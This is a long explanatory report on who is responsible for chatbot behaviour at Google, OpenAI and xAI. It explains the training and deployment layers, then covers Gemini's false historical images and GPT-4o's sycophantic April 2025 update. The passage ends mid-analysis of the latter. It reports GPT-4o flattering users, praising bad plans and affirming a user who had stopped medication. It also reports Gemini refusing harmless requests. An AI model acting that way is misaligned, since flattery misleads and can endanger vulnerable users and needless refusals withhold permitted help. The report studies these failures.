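# Responsibility for model behavior at Google, OpenAI and xAI: the Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok failures

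## How a chatbot's behavior is set and who is responsible for it

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok all run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce a reply piece by piece. *Model behavior* means how such a model answers ordinary users: its tone, honesty and political slant, what it refuses, and how readily it disagrees.

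Between February 2024 and July 2025, models from Google, OpenAI and xAI misbehaved in public. Gemini generated historically inaccurate images of people. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. Grok pushed political messages and later praised Hitler. The companies' checks before release did not prevent any of these failures.

One explanation is that two groups of staff each thought the behavior was the other's responsibility, so neither took charge of it. Safety teams (also called responsible AI, trust and safety, or safety systems) are supposed to find and reduce harm from a model. Product teams build and run the application, and their superiors judge them by its use and quality. Other possible explanations are that nobody had written the right test, that a manager overruled a warning, or that the instruction came from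 the top of the company. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how a chatbot's answer is produced, because several groups of people influence every answer.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user types: "I want to quit my job and live off my paintings. Good idea?"

The reply starts from a model that has been through pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from a vast collection of material. For Gemini 3 Pro, the collection included web documents, code, images, audio and video, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the fact sheet published with the model. Such a collection contains pep talks, tables of artists' incomes and angry letters of resignation. After pre-training alone, a model could continue the painter's message in any of these styles, because nothing yet steers it toward the useful one.

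Post-training narrows the range of a model's behavior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of the GPT-4o failure, describes the process. Developers first train the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. One signal may score correctness, another safety, and another whether users like the answer. The relative weights of the signals matter as much as the signals themselves. If the signal for pleasing people outweighs the signal for candor, the model becomes more likely to praise a user's bad idea.

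Reward signals can also teach behavior that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one example to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward signal for that personality scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins, a bias the company found in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The Nerdy option accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Yet during training, mentions of the creatures increased at nearly the same rate in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, probably because developers reused some of the model's own outputs as training examples. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025. By the time its researchers found the cause, the next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training, so staff added a written instruction to reduce the mentions.

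That kind of stopgap usually goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's message. Users normally never see it, but a line such as "keep answers short" or "do not give financial advice" changes the reply immediately, without retraining. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, compared the system prompts for two generations of Claude, the model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The older prompt contained many small corrections for known mistakes. The newer prompt had none of these, presumably because post-training had fixed the mistakes.

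Some applications also rewrite the user's request, which is common in image generation. If a user asks for "an artist in a studio", a language model may expand the phrase into a paragraph about the light, the clothes and the person's looks, and the image generator works from that paragraph. Whoever writes the instructions for the expansion can add details the user never requested.

Filters outside the model inspect the request or the draft reply and can block either. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists safety filters alongside "conditional system instructions", which steer the model only in certain circumstances. For instance, a hint of despair in the painter's message could trigger instructions about crisis lines.

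Ordinary software joins all of this together. It controls which version of the model is used, how much of the earlier conversation the model receives, and how long it reasons before replying. Mistakes in this software can look like a change in the model's character. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, explains why the company's programming assistant had seemed to get worse even though the underlying models had not changed. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug had erased the record of Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn, which made it seem forgetful. A new line in the system prompt, meant to reduce wordiness, had made its code worse. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface noticed no decline, because none of these changes applied there.

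Who controls each layer varies from company to company. The usual pattern at a large developer is roughly this:

| Layer | Usual controller | Time to make a change |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | Research and data teams | Months |
| Post-training | Research teams, with data and reward signals from safety teams | Weeks to months |
| System prompt | Product team, often together with researchers who work on behavior | Minutes |
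| Rewriting of requests | Product team | Minutes to days |
| Filters | Safety team | Hours for a simple rule, weeks for a retrained filter |
| Joining code | Product engineers | Hours to days |

Reverting to an older model is much quicker than training a new one. OpenAI took about 24 hours to withdraw the faulty GPT-4o update, though it had already softened its effects with a new system prompt the night before.

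The table also shows that a division between safety and product teams, however clear, can leave out people who shape a chatbot's behavior. Post-training probably affects a chatbot's manner more than any other layer does, and the researchers responsible for it often belong to neither kind of team. In the job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, OpenAI places its Personality & Model Behavior team under post-training and asks for experience with reward models. In another advertisement, OpenAI describes a team that builds the training data and graders behind its agents' personality and then carries the results into products.

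### Checks before a release

Companies test a model in several ways before releasing it. The cheapest is offline evaluation, in which testers run the model on a fixed set of prompts and people or software score the answers. The test is repeatable, but it can only catch problems that the testers thought to cover. For example, a set of a thousand mathematics problems doesn't show how the model responds to aspiring painters who ask about their work.

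Safety evaluations apply the same method to harm. In a guide for developers, Google distinguishes the tests that a model's developers run during development from "assurance evaluations", which a separate group runs at milestones. That group closely guards its test data and gives the developers only general findings, presumably so that they cannot train the model to the test. In red teaming, which is less scripted, testers try to make the model fail. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used specialists from outside the model team, along with automated attacks to test the model more widely.

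In expert testing, experienced staff talk to the model at length and use their judgment to report whether something seems off. OpenAI informally calls this "vibe checks". The A/B test comes last. A small share of real users get the new version, and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. It looks at thumbs up or down, preferences between two answers, and how much people use the product. An A/B test measures what people like, so it is a poor guard against *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what pleases them instead of what is true or good for them.

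For responsibility, the type of test matters less than what happens when a model does badly on it. A check is *launch-blocking* if failure stops the release. For other checks, the developer only records the score, perhaps publishes it, and releases the model anyway. The Gemini 3 Pro card contains both sorts. On child safety, the model had to meet "required launch thresholds" set by expert teams. For the tone of refusals and for unjustified refusals, the card gives only the change from the previous model (tone improved by 7.9%) and no threshold. A recorded score can get worse without delaying the release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a later model card, shows automated text safety 1.17 percentage points worse than in the previous model. Releasing the model anyway may be reasonable. Google DeepMind expects such scores to fluctuate, and when some fell for Gemini 3 Pro, its staff read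 the flagged answers and judged nearly all of them false alarms or minor. Still, the decision there rested on somebody's judgment rather than on a rule. OpenAI was in a similar position in the spring of 2025, when it used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to "track overall progress".

A chatbot may also go through more than one review. As of February 2026, a forum at Google DeepMind approves new Gemini models, while separate reviews cover the applications that use them. This lets specialists examine what they know best. But separate reviews can miss behavior that appears only when a particular model is given an application's instructions. The model reviewers may never see those instructions, and the application reviewers may assume that the model has already passed.

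### What counts as an ownership gap

When many people contribute to an outcome, it becomes hard to say who is responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, called this "the problem of many hands." *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) applies the idea to AI and argues that a trained model makes the problem worse because it merges the judgments of everyone who contributed into a single object. The public then blames the object and overlooks the people and institutions behind it.

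There is evidence that people inside companies also lose track of who is responsible. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles about generative AI. Of those surveyed, 77% named uncertainty about what "responsibility" looks like as a difficulty. Some of the managers interviewed, mostly at larger and more specialized firms, assumed another team had dealt with it. "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one said. This is a little worrying because engineers and ethicists tend to regard product managers as the gatekeepers. Another manager pointed out that promotions depend on shipping products. Interviews in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) found the same problem in compliance work, where departments did not want the responsibility and thought another department should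 have it. Smith and colleagues recruited people who use generative AI or build it into products, in industries from retail to finance, which is different work from training a chatbot for hundreds of millions of users. Neither study is about Google, OpenAI or xAI, so while they make it plausible that responsibility gets lost in this way, they cannot show that it did at any of the three companies.

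That takes evidence from the cases, and three questions help to sort it:

1. Who could change the behavior?
2. Who had the job of checking it?
3. Who could stop the release over it?

As a working definition, an *ownership gap* is a behavior for which no single team had all three of these: the duty to check it, a test for it and the authority to stop a release over it. A team has that authority even if someone else makes the final decision, as long as a rule holds up the launch when the model fails the team's test.

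A weakness of this definition is that after any failure, a critic can describe the behavior so narrowly that no team was checking for it. The fair question is whether anyone was in charge of the general kind of behavior, such as flattery or political slant, before the failure. It also matters which of the three parts was missing, because each requires a different fix. For example, a team that had the duty and the authority but no test needs a test, which a reorganization would not provide.

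Two other situations can look from outside as if nobody owned the behavior. In one, the team responsible checked the behavior and objected, but somebody more senior released the model anyway. In the other, colleagues bypassed the team, for example by editing a live system prompt without showing the edit to its reviewers. Assigning an owner fixes neither problem, because the behavior already had one. An overruled team needs more power, or at least a route to someone who has it. If the team was bypassed, it needs change control, meaning rules on who may alter a running system, who must approve the change and how the company records it.

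The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code from July 2025, already provides a template for assigning responsibility for the gravest risks. It asks makers of the most advanced models to assign four jobs: overseeing how risk is managed, owning the risk, monitoring the owners, and assuring the board that the arrangement works. Heads of research or product may own a risk, but in the code's standard arrangement the executive who monitors them must not also run research or product. The code covers only "systemic" risks, so a company could follow it closely and still have nobody responsible for whether its chatbot flatters people.

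### What outsiders can know

Much of the evidence about the three companies comes from the companies themselves. After a bad failure, a company may publish a *post-mortem*, an account of what went wrong and what it will change. Post-mortems are often the only source for the technical cause, which the good ones describe in frank detail. Companies are much vaguer in them about the people involved. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update and Anthropic's account of its coding assistant both use "we" throughout, and neither names the team that made the decision.

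Leaked memos are good evidence of who reports to whom. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, from September 2025, drew on a staff memo to report that a group of about 14 researchers had been moved within the company and given a new boss, which an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed. But such a memo is little evidence of whether those researchers could ever have stopped a launch. Current and former employees can sometimes answer that question in interviews, but they often speak anonymously and know only one part of the company, and occasionally they have a grievance.

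Outsiders rarely see a company's organization chart, or even proof that a check took place. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025 without a model card, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had carried out its pre-release tests and that the report was "forthcoming". A week later Google still had not published the report, so outsiders had only its statement that the tests had taken place. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose, including how they organize the employees who build and deploy their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although part of the drop may reflect a new set of questions. Google and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36, and xAI tied for last place with 14.

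The thin record makes some explanations harder to confirm than others. An overruled warning can be traced through emails or the person who gave it, and an unauthorized edit through a log. When a company had no test for a behavior, or nobody clearly responsible for it, there is no such trace, and the best evidence available to outsiders is usually the company's own admission. Such admissions deserve some caution, since a missing test is less embarrassing to admit than a warning that managers heard and set aside.

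## Google's Gemini images of people, February 2024

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to its chatbot Bard, which it renamed Gemini on February 8. Complaints about the generator's images of people took more than two weeks to intensify.

Users of X began posting Gemini images that were plainly false, including Black Founding Fathers, a woman as pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era (Michigan Public, 2024). Users also complained that Gemini often would not draw white people when asked. The Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced the images, so some may have come from people trying to make Gemini fail, but Google did not contest them. On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from making any images of people (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 2024).

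Much of the anger began on X. Elon Musk, who owns X and also runs Google's competitor xAI, helped spread it. Within days, people were also complaining about Gemini's text. Albergotti (2024), a journalist at the news site Semafor, wrote that Gemini had produced text calling it a toss-up whether Musk or Adolf Hitler had been worse for society. Investors sold shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its market value fell by $70 billion to $90 billion, depending on the account.

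### Google's explanation

Google's official explanation came on February 23 from Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran Search and, at the time, the Gemini app. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), he admitted two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests that "should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, so it refused harmless requests.

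Raghavan defended the aim of the tuning, saying that because Gemini has users all over the world, someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see more than one ethnicity. Image generators do this poorly without tuning. The Associated Press noted that studies have found they tend to draw lighter-skinned men. Google's own generator showed a worse bias before its release, when employees found that the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people, according to a Wired report that Android Authority summarized in *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025). Without some correction, Google would probably have faced a scandal over these biases instead.

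The refusals are harder to explain. Raghavan gave no examples, and nobody outside Google has shown what caused them. It could have been the chatbot's training, a filter on the request or a check on the finished picture. On the day of the post, Associated Press reporters asked for images of the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square, and Gemini declined each time. Google had already switched off images of people by then, which may have caused these refusals. But one reply mentioned the "trivialization of sensitive topics", which looks like the caution Raghavan described.

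Over-caution also doesn't explain why users complained specifically about refusals to depict white people. A model that was only overcautious about race should have refused requests for Black people just as often. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group, and that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one. The post does not explain why the refusals seemed so lopsided. The evidence that they were lopsided comes from screenshots rather than a systematic count, so it's hard to know how large the effect was.

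### From the request to the picture

"Tuning" could mean that Google had retrained Imagen 2, the model that draws the pictures, or that Google altered each request before Imagen 2 received it.

The most detailed account is Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, an article in the opinionated outlet Pirate Wires that draws on interviews with unnamed Google employees. According to Solana's sources, Gemini passed every request for a picture to a smaller language model that existed only to rewrite it. Google had trained this rewriter on examples from another language model, which worked from a several-page "preamble" about diversity. The rewriter might turn "show me an auto mechanic" into requests for an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, a Black woman mechanic holding a wrench and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. The image model then checked these descriptions against ordinary safety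 rules, drew the pictures and checked the results again.

Solana's article is a polemic, and Google has not publicly confirmed the design it describes. But the description is specific, and it fits Raghavan's post. Raghavan called the Gemini app "a specific product", separate from Search and from Google's underlying AI models, and described the tuning as part of building the image feature for that app. A prompt rewriter would be part of the app, whereas retraining Imagen 2 to draw a wider range of people would have put the fault in an underlying model. Raghavan had a commercial reason not to blame the models, since Google's other products depend on them. Even so, it is significant that a company executive and a hostile journalist both placed the fault somewhere between the user and the image model. Rewriting is the most likely mechanism, but the public evidence does not prove it.

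Such a system can produce a false picture. For example, a user might ask for "a group of US senators in 1850". Every senator then was a white man, so a picture that showed anyone else as a senator would be false.

1. Gemini recognizes a request for a picture and passes it to the rewriter.
2. The rewriter's training has taught it to specify a mixture of ethnicities and genders whenever the user has not specified any. This user hasn't, so the request becomes "a Black woman senator at a lectern, an Asian senator in a frock coat and a Native American senator holding papers, 1850".
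3. Imagen 2 draws exactly that.
4. The safety check looks for things such as self-harm, children and real people. It finds none and releases the picture.

The picture is wrong even though every part of the system worked as intended. The rewriter should have varied the people only when the time, place and event left open who they were, but that rule is harder to apply than to write. Android Authority reports that users who asked for a US senator in the 1800s got people of color instead of white men. Yet two Black men served in the Senate in the 1870s, so even "always draw white men" would be slightly wrong for that request. Applying the rule correctly takes a fair amount of historical knowledge, which a small language model may lack.

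The design would also have made the fault slower to fix than a bad line in a system prompt. If Solana's sources are right, Google had trained the diversity rule into the rewriter, so engineers would have had to produce new examples and retrain it.

### The teams behind the feature

At least four parts of Google shared responsibility for the pictures. The Gemini app belonged to a team under Sissie Hsiao in Raghavan's division, Knowledge & Information. Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had built Imagen 2 and the language models behind the chatbot, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024). Several Responsible AI teams worked in Google Research. The global affairs division, better known for lobbying and public policy, contained Trust and Safety and a small group called Responsible Innovation.

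Solana's sources did not say which of these groups ran the rewriter. They said that product staff had embraced it and that the Responsible AI team had championed it, far more than Trust and Safety had, whom they described as pragmatic. One person close to the work said it took "probably half of our engineering hours". If that is roughly true, Google can hardly have neglected how Gemini depicted people. Staff whose job was to reduce harm had worked hard to prevent stereotyped pictures, and their work led to false ones. This doesn't fit the familiar story of a product team going ahead over a safety team's objections.

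The Responsible Innovation team had the job closest to an independent check. Jen Gennai founded it in 2018 to apply Google's published AI principles to its products. Google's profile *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* describes a team of specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice who would "validate that outputs align with our commitments" to fairness, safety and accountability. The team was small for such a wide task, with about 30 people according to BTW Media. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that it completed more than 500 reviews in 2023, or about ten a week, including one of Bard. Hundreds of other employees worked on AI oversight, but this team's remit covered all of Google's core services.

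In January 2024, Google broke up the team. Gennai and the lead specialist on the AI principles left the team, and about 90% of the remaining staff moved to Trust and Safety, which mostly fights abuse of Google's services. A spokesperson said the move would strengthen and expand the work but would not say how the reviews would continue.

The image generator came out within weeks, but there is no public evidence on whether the team reviewed it. Even an intact team might not have made much difference, because most teams at Google did not have to consult it. An unnamed former employee made the same complaint more strongly in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. The source said that product groups and fairness reviewers worked under different leaders, with no "forcing function" to bring them together, and that product teams could refuse when reviewers asked them to run tests. The source also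 said that Google assigned reviews through an online form with no alerts and usually no deadlines, and that some reviewers had no technical background. A Google spokesperson called these the old claims of one person and an inaccurate picture of how the company launches AI products. The claims about the form and the reviewers' backgrounds rest on that one source, but Digital Watch also reports that consultation was optional for most teams, which makes the central complaint more believable.

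### Why the reviews did not stop it

According to SiliconANGLE, Bloomberg's sources said that Google had allowed Gemini to generate images of people only after multiple internal reviews, but had not tested "all the ways that the feature might deliver unexpected results". In early March, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told programmers at an event that the company had messed up, mostly because it had not tested thoroughly.

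No company can test every possible request, but this admission matters because the requests were ordinary. In a post reproduced by Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, the pollster Nate Silver wrote that asking for a group of people such as Vikings or hockey players is "the base case, not an edge case", and that the real question was how Google had approved something so predictable. He was right about the requests, since a tester with a list of 20 historical scenes would very likely have found the problem in an afternoon.

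One plausible reason the reviews missed it is that reviewers were looking for other problems. Raghavan's post lists those that Google had tuned the feature to avoid: violent images, sexually explicit images, depictions of real people, and a narrow range of ethnicities. A picture of a Black woman as a senator in 1850 has none of these problems, and would even have scored well on a test that measured variety.

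The other possible reason is that the testers used a different version of the generator from the one users got. According to Wired, some employees tried an "uncensored" version before release. If that version lacked the rewriter, they could see the stereotypes that Imagen 2 produced by itself but not the errors that the rewriter would add.

Those employees asked for more time to deal with the stereotypes and urged the product team to block images of people altogether, because they feared Gemini would show someone in an insensitive light. The product team released the feature with people in it. This is the best evidence that Google ignored a warning, but the employees had warned about a different fault. Android Authority interpreted the failure as Google overcorrecting in response to their feedback. If so, their warning helped to cause the failure, although blocking images of people would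 have prevented it.

Solana reports a warning that matched the actual fault much more closely. People close to the project said that the Gemini team had heard about "overdiversification" before launch and understood that the diversity system made ordinary results worse. If this is accurate, Brin's explanation is too generous, because somebody had found the fault and Google released the feature anyway. But the claim depends on unnamed people, who may have had grudges, and nobody has published the warning or named the person who received it.

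The ownership gap, as defined earlier, was partial. Several teams had a duty to check how Gemini depicted people, and at least some tests existed, though apparently none for historical accuracy. The strongest evidence is for a lack of authority, since neither the testers Wired described nor the Responsible Innovation team seems to have been able to delay the launch. Wired had also reported that managers overruled people who wanted to delay Bard in 2023. Google answered that none of the teams with "a role in green-lighting or blocking a launch" had recommended against it. That implies some teams could block a launch, but it doesn't rule out objections from teams that could not. Google has not identified the teams with that power or said whether any of them examined the image generator.

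### Company culture and the race with OpenAI

Many critics blamed a political outlook shared by Google's employees rather than the company's tests and reviews. They thought this outlook made the false pictures seem normal and made objecting to them risky. Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, heard this from several former employees, one of whom recalled policing "my own actions and language" every day at work. An essay in the newsletter Big Technology complained that executives had become inaccessible and that staff could no longer ask hard questions. Stratechery compared Google with Microsoft in 2010, when employees celebrated the completion of Windows Phone 7 by parading with hearses for the iPhone and the BlackBerry.

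Google's culture could explain why the diversity rule was so strong and why employees who noticed the results kept quiet. Solana's account of the engineering hours provides some evidence for the first claim. The second fits less well with the same article, since Solana's sources also said that the team received warnings. Albergotti rejected the cultural explanation because most AI companies try to keep their generators from drawing only white men as doctors or lawyers, and OpenAI had faced criticism for images that did this. Albergotti thought Google's mistake was in how it built its guardrails. That seems right but incomplete, since a political outlook can also affect which mistakes people look for.

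Another objection is that the cultural explanation assumes a company more united than Google was. TheWrap's *Inside the Crisis at Google* argued that culture-war accounts gave the company's "organizational coherence a bit too much credit". Solana, who detests the politics at Google, similarly wrote that "nobody's in charge". Thousands of people had worked on pieces of the product, rarely with one another, and none of the employees Solana spoke to could name a person responsible for the failure. Critics on X blamed Jack Krawczyk, Gemini's product lead. But as described in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias* (Hetzner, 2024), their case was about his political views and did not identify any decision he had made about the image generator.

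The other rival explanation is haste. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and alarmed Google's management, which gave Hsiao's team 100 days to build a competitor. Quartz reported that Hsiao told Wired the work was "like sprinting a marathon" and that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast". The Responsible Innovation team normally took months over a review, but managers wanted reviews done faster. Its reviewers worked evenings and weekends and still could not keep up with Bard's new models and features. The former employee who spoke to Fox Business added that promotions at Google depended on launching products.

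Google's own record on Imagen is perhaps better evidence than any of these recollections. In 2022, its researchers warned that the first version raised concerns about social bias and cited them as a reason not to release a public demonstration. Less than two years later, Google put Imagen 2 into a public chatbot. The Associated Press attributed the change to competition. But Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors in March 2024 that Google had made "a very, very conscious decision" not to rush out a chatbot.

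Most of the testimony about haste concerns Bard in late 2022 and early 2023, not the image generator a year later. Haste readily explains why a product team would refuse requests for more time, or include images of people at launch when it could have left them out. It does not explain as well why nobody tested a few prompts for images of Vikings.

### What Google changed

On February 27, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and that this was "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, along with "updated product guidelines, improved launch processes, robust evals" and more red teaming. Google confirmed to Fortune that the memo was real. The list covers almost everything that could have gone wrong but doesn't identify what did, or who would have the power to stop the next launch.

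Schindler told investors on March 6 that Google was carrying out a "very, very deep postmortem", which might lead to changes in the company's structure or launch processes (Alphabet, 2024). Google does not seem to have published the result. Raghavan's post, written within a day of the pause, remains the fullest official explanation. It does not identify the team that tuned the feature, the reviewers who checked it or the person who approved it.

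Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in late February that images of people might return within a few weeks. But Google only began restoring the feature at the end of August 2024, about six months after the pause, with a newer model, Imagen 3. At first, only paying subscribers could generate the images, and only in English.

The structural changes started in April, when Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future*, a note to employees, that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built". Other responsibility teams had recently joined Trust and Safety, which was expanding its testing of AI. Pichai wrote that these moves created "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". Google was also standardizing its launch requirements for AI features, which implies that the requirements had differed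 between teams.

It is not clear how much of this was a response to the false images. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* presented the changes in the context of the Gemini controversy, but Pichai's note doesn't mention the controversy and gives faster work and simpler decisions as the main purpose of the reorganization. The teams that had "recently" joined Trust and Safety presumably included the Responsible Innovation staff, whom Google had moved in January, before the complaints about the images began. Of the changes, the standardized launch requirements look most like a remedy, since optional reviews were one of the weaknesses. Google has not said which tests the requirements include or whether a failed test stops a launch.

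Moving the Responsible AI staff to Google DeepMind put them in the same division as the people who made Imagen 2. But Raghavan attributed the fault to the Gemini app, which stayed in a different division for another six months.

On October 17, 2024, Pichai (2024) announced in *The AI opportunity* that Hsiao's Gemini app team would join Google DeepMind under Hassabis, while Raghavan gave up the division to become Google's chief technologist. Pichai said the change would improve feedback between the teams, speed up deployment of new models and make post-training more efficient. He did not present it as a safety measure, but it may have done more for accountability than the April moves, because a single executive below Pichai, Hassabis, was now responsible for both the app and the models. In February, the two had been separate on the organization chart, and Raghavan could describe them that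 way.

A shared boss does not guarantee careful launches. After Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its model card in 2025, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune that the company had promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023 and again under a G7 code of conduct. Google would not tell Fortune whether the British or American government AI safety institutes had tested the model. A late model card matters much less than a false picture, but the episode suggests that Google could put a launch date ahead of even its written commitments.

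### Who answers for Gemini in late 2026

Google reorganized its AI leadership again in August 2026. Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and would hand over day-to-day management. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge of Gemini model development, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers, and reports to Pichai. If Gemini generated images of Black Nazis today, Kavukcuoglu would be the executive responsible for both the model and the app.

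Later that month Google announced that an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people would move from Google DeepMind to global affairs in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Much of the coverage is based on one Wall Street Journal article. According to one summary, Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026), the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. It also studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users, work that directly concerns model behavior.

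Members of the team told managers that the move to global affairs would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the Gemini teams were building, and some asked to transfer to research groups. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports the same fears. They run counter to Google's reasoning in April 2024, when it moved such staff into the laboratory so that they would be close to the models. A team that no longer works for Kavukcuoglu could in principle object more freely to a Gemini release, but global affairs also runs Google's lobbying, so the team's new superiors have their own reasons to avoid an embarrassing finding. A later section considers whether safety staff do better inside or outside the group that builds a model.

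The timing of the changes is also a concern. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described a laboratory under strain that August, and the managers who announced the changes wanted faster progress. Google has not said publicly whether the relocated team can vote in the forum that approves new Gemini models or in the separate reviews of applications, or whether it can delay a release when it finds a problem.

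## OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025

The sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update came from the model's post-training, whereas the fault in Google's pictures fourteen months earlier probably arose somewhere between the user and the image model. Some OpenAI employees sensed the problem before the release.

By April 2025, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for almost a year, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. By its own count, OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launch.

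### The update and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on April 24 and finished the next day. The company expected users to find the change fairly subtle. Its release notes for April 25 list better handling of memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

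Many users hated the new personality. One of them asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. VentureBeat (2025) described a Reddit post in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it.

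Other replies were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Some people who posted such exchanges were only pretending, to see how far the chatbot would go. OpenAI still acknowledged that the updated model fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering users.

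By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday they gathered in an improvised "war room" in San Francisco and began restoring an earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. According to The Decoder (2025), Altman announced on Tuesday that free users already had the older version and that paying users would get it later that day.

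The new system prompt could not have fully fixed the problem. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that once training has made a model sycophantic, the sycophancy is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can simply switch it off. A bad prompt may have contributed at first. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". But OpenAI replaced the whole model, and its later explanations were mainly about training.

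### How training came to favor flattery

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called that post "relatively thin" and much preferred the longer account of May 2.

According to OpenAI's longer account, its engineers usually test many small adjustments to a model's training separately, then combine the promising ones into a new version. This update included better use of user feedback, better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the sycophancy in combination.

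The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggested that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict these ratings. Reinforcement learning requires scores for answers that no user has seen, and such a model can provide them.

A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret because people may click it for a correct answer or a kind one. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Thumbs ratings are given by that same person. A painter who asks whether a portfolio is good enough for a gallery has a personal interest in the answer that a professional rater reading the same exchange does not.

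An example with invented numbers shows how such a signal can change a model. Suppose the model writes the painter two answers, one frank about the portfolio's weaknesses and one flattering. The primary reward signal mainly scores quality, and the thumbs signal scores how likely the painter is to click thumbs-up.

| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs signal |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 |

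Let *w* be the weight on thumbs, so that the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*. The total scores are:

- Frank: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.3*w* = 0.8 − 0.5*w*
- Flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.5 + 0.4*w* is greater than 0.8 − 0.5*w*, which is when *w* is greater than one third. At a weight of 0.3, the frank answer wins by 0.65 to 0.62. At 0.4, it loses by 0.60 to 0.66, and training makes flattery more likely. The two answers' scores on the primary signal haven't changed, but that signal no longer has enough weight to decide the result. This is what OpenAI meant when it wrote that the changes had weakened the primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

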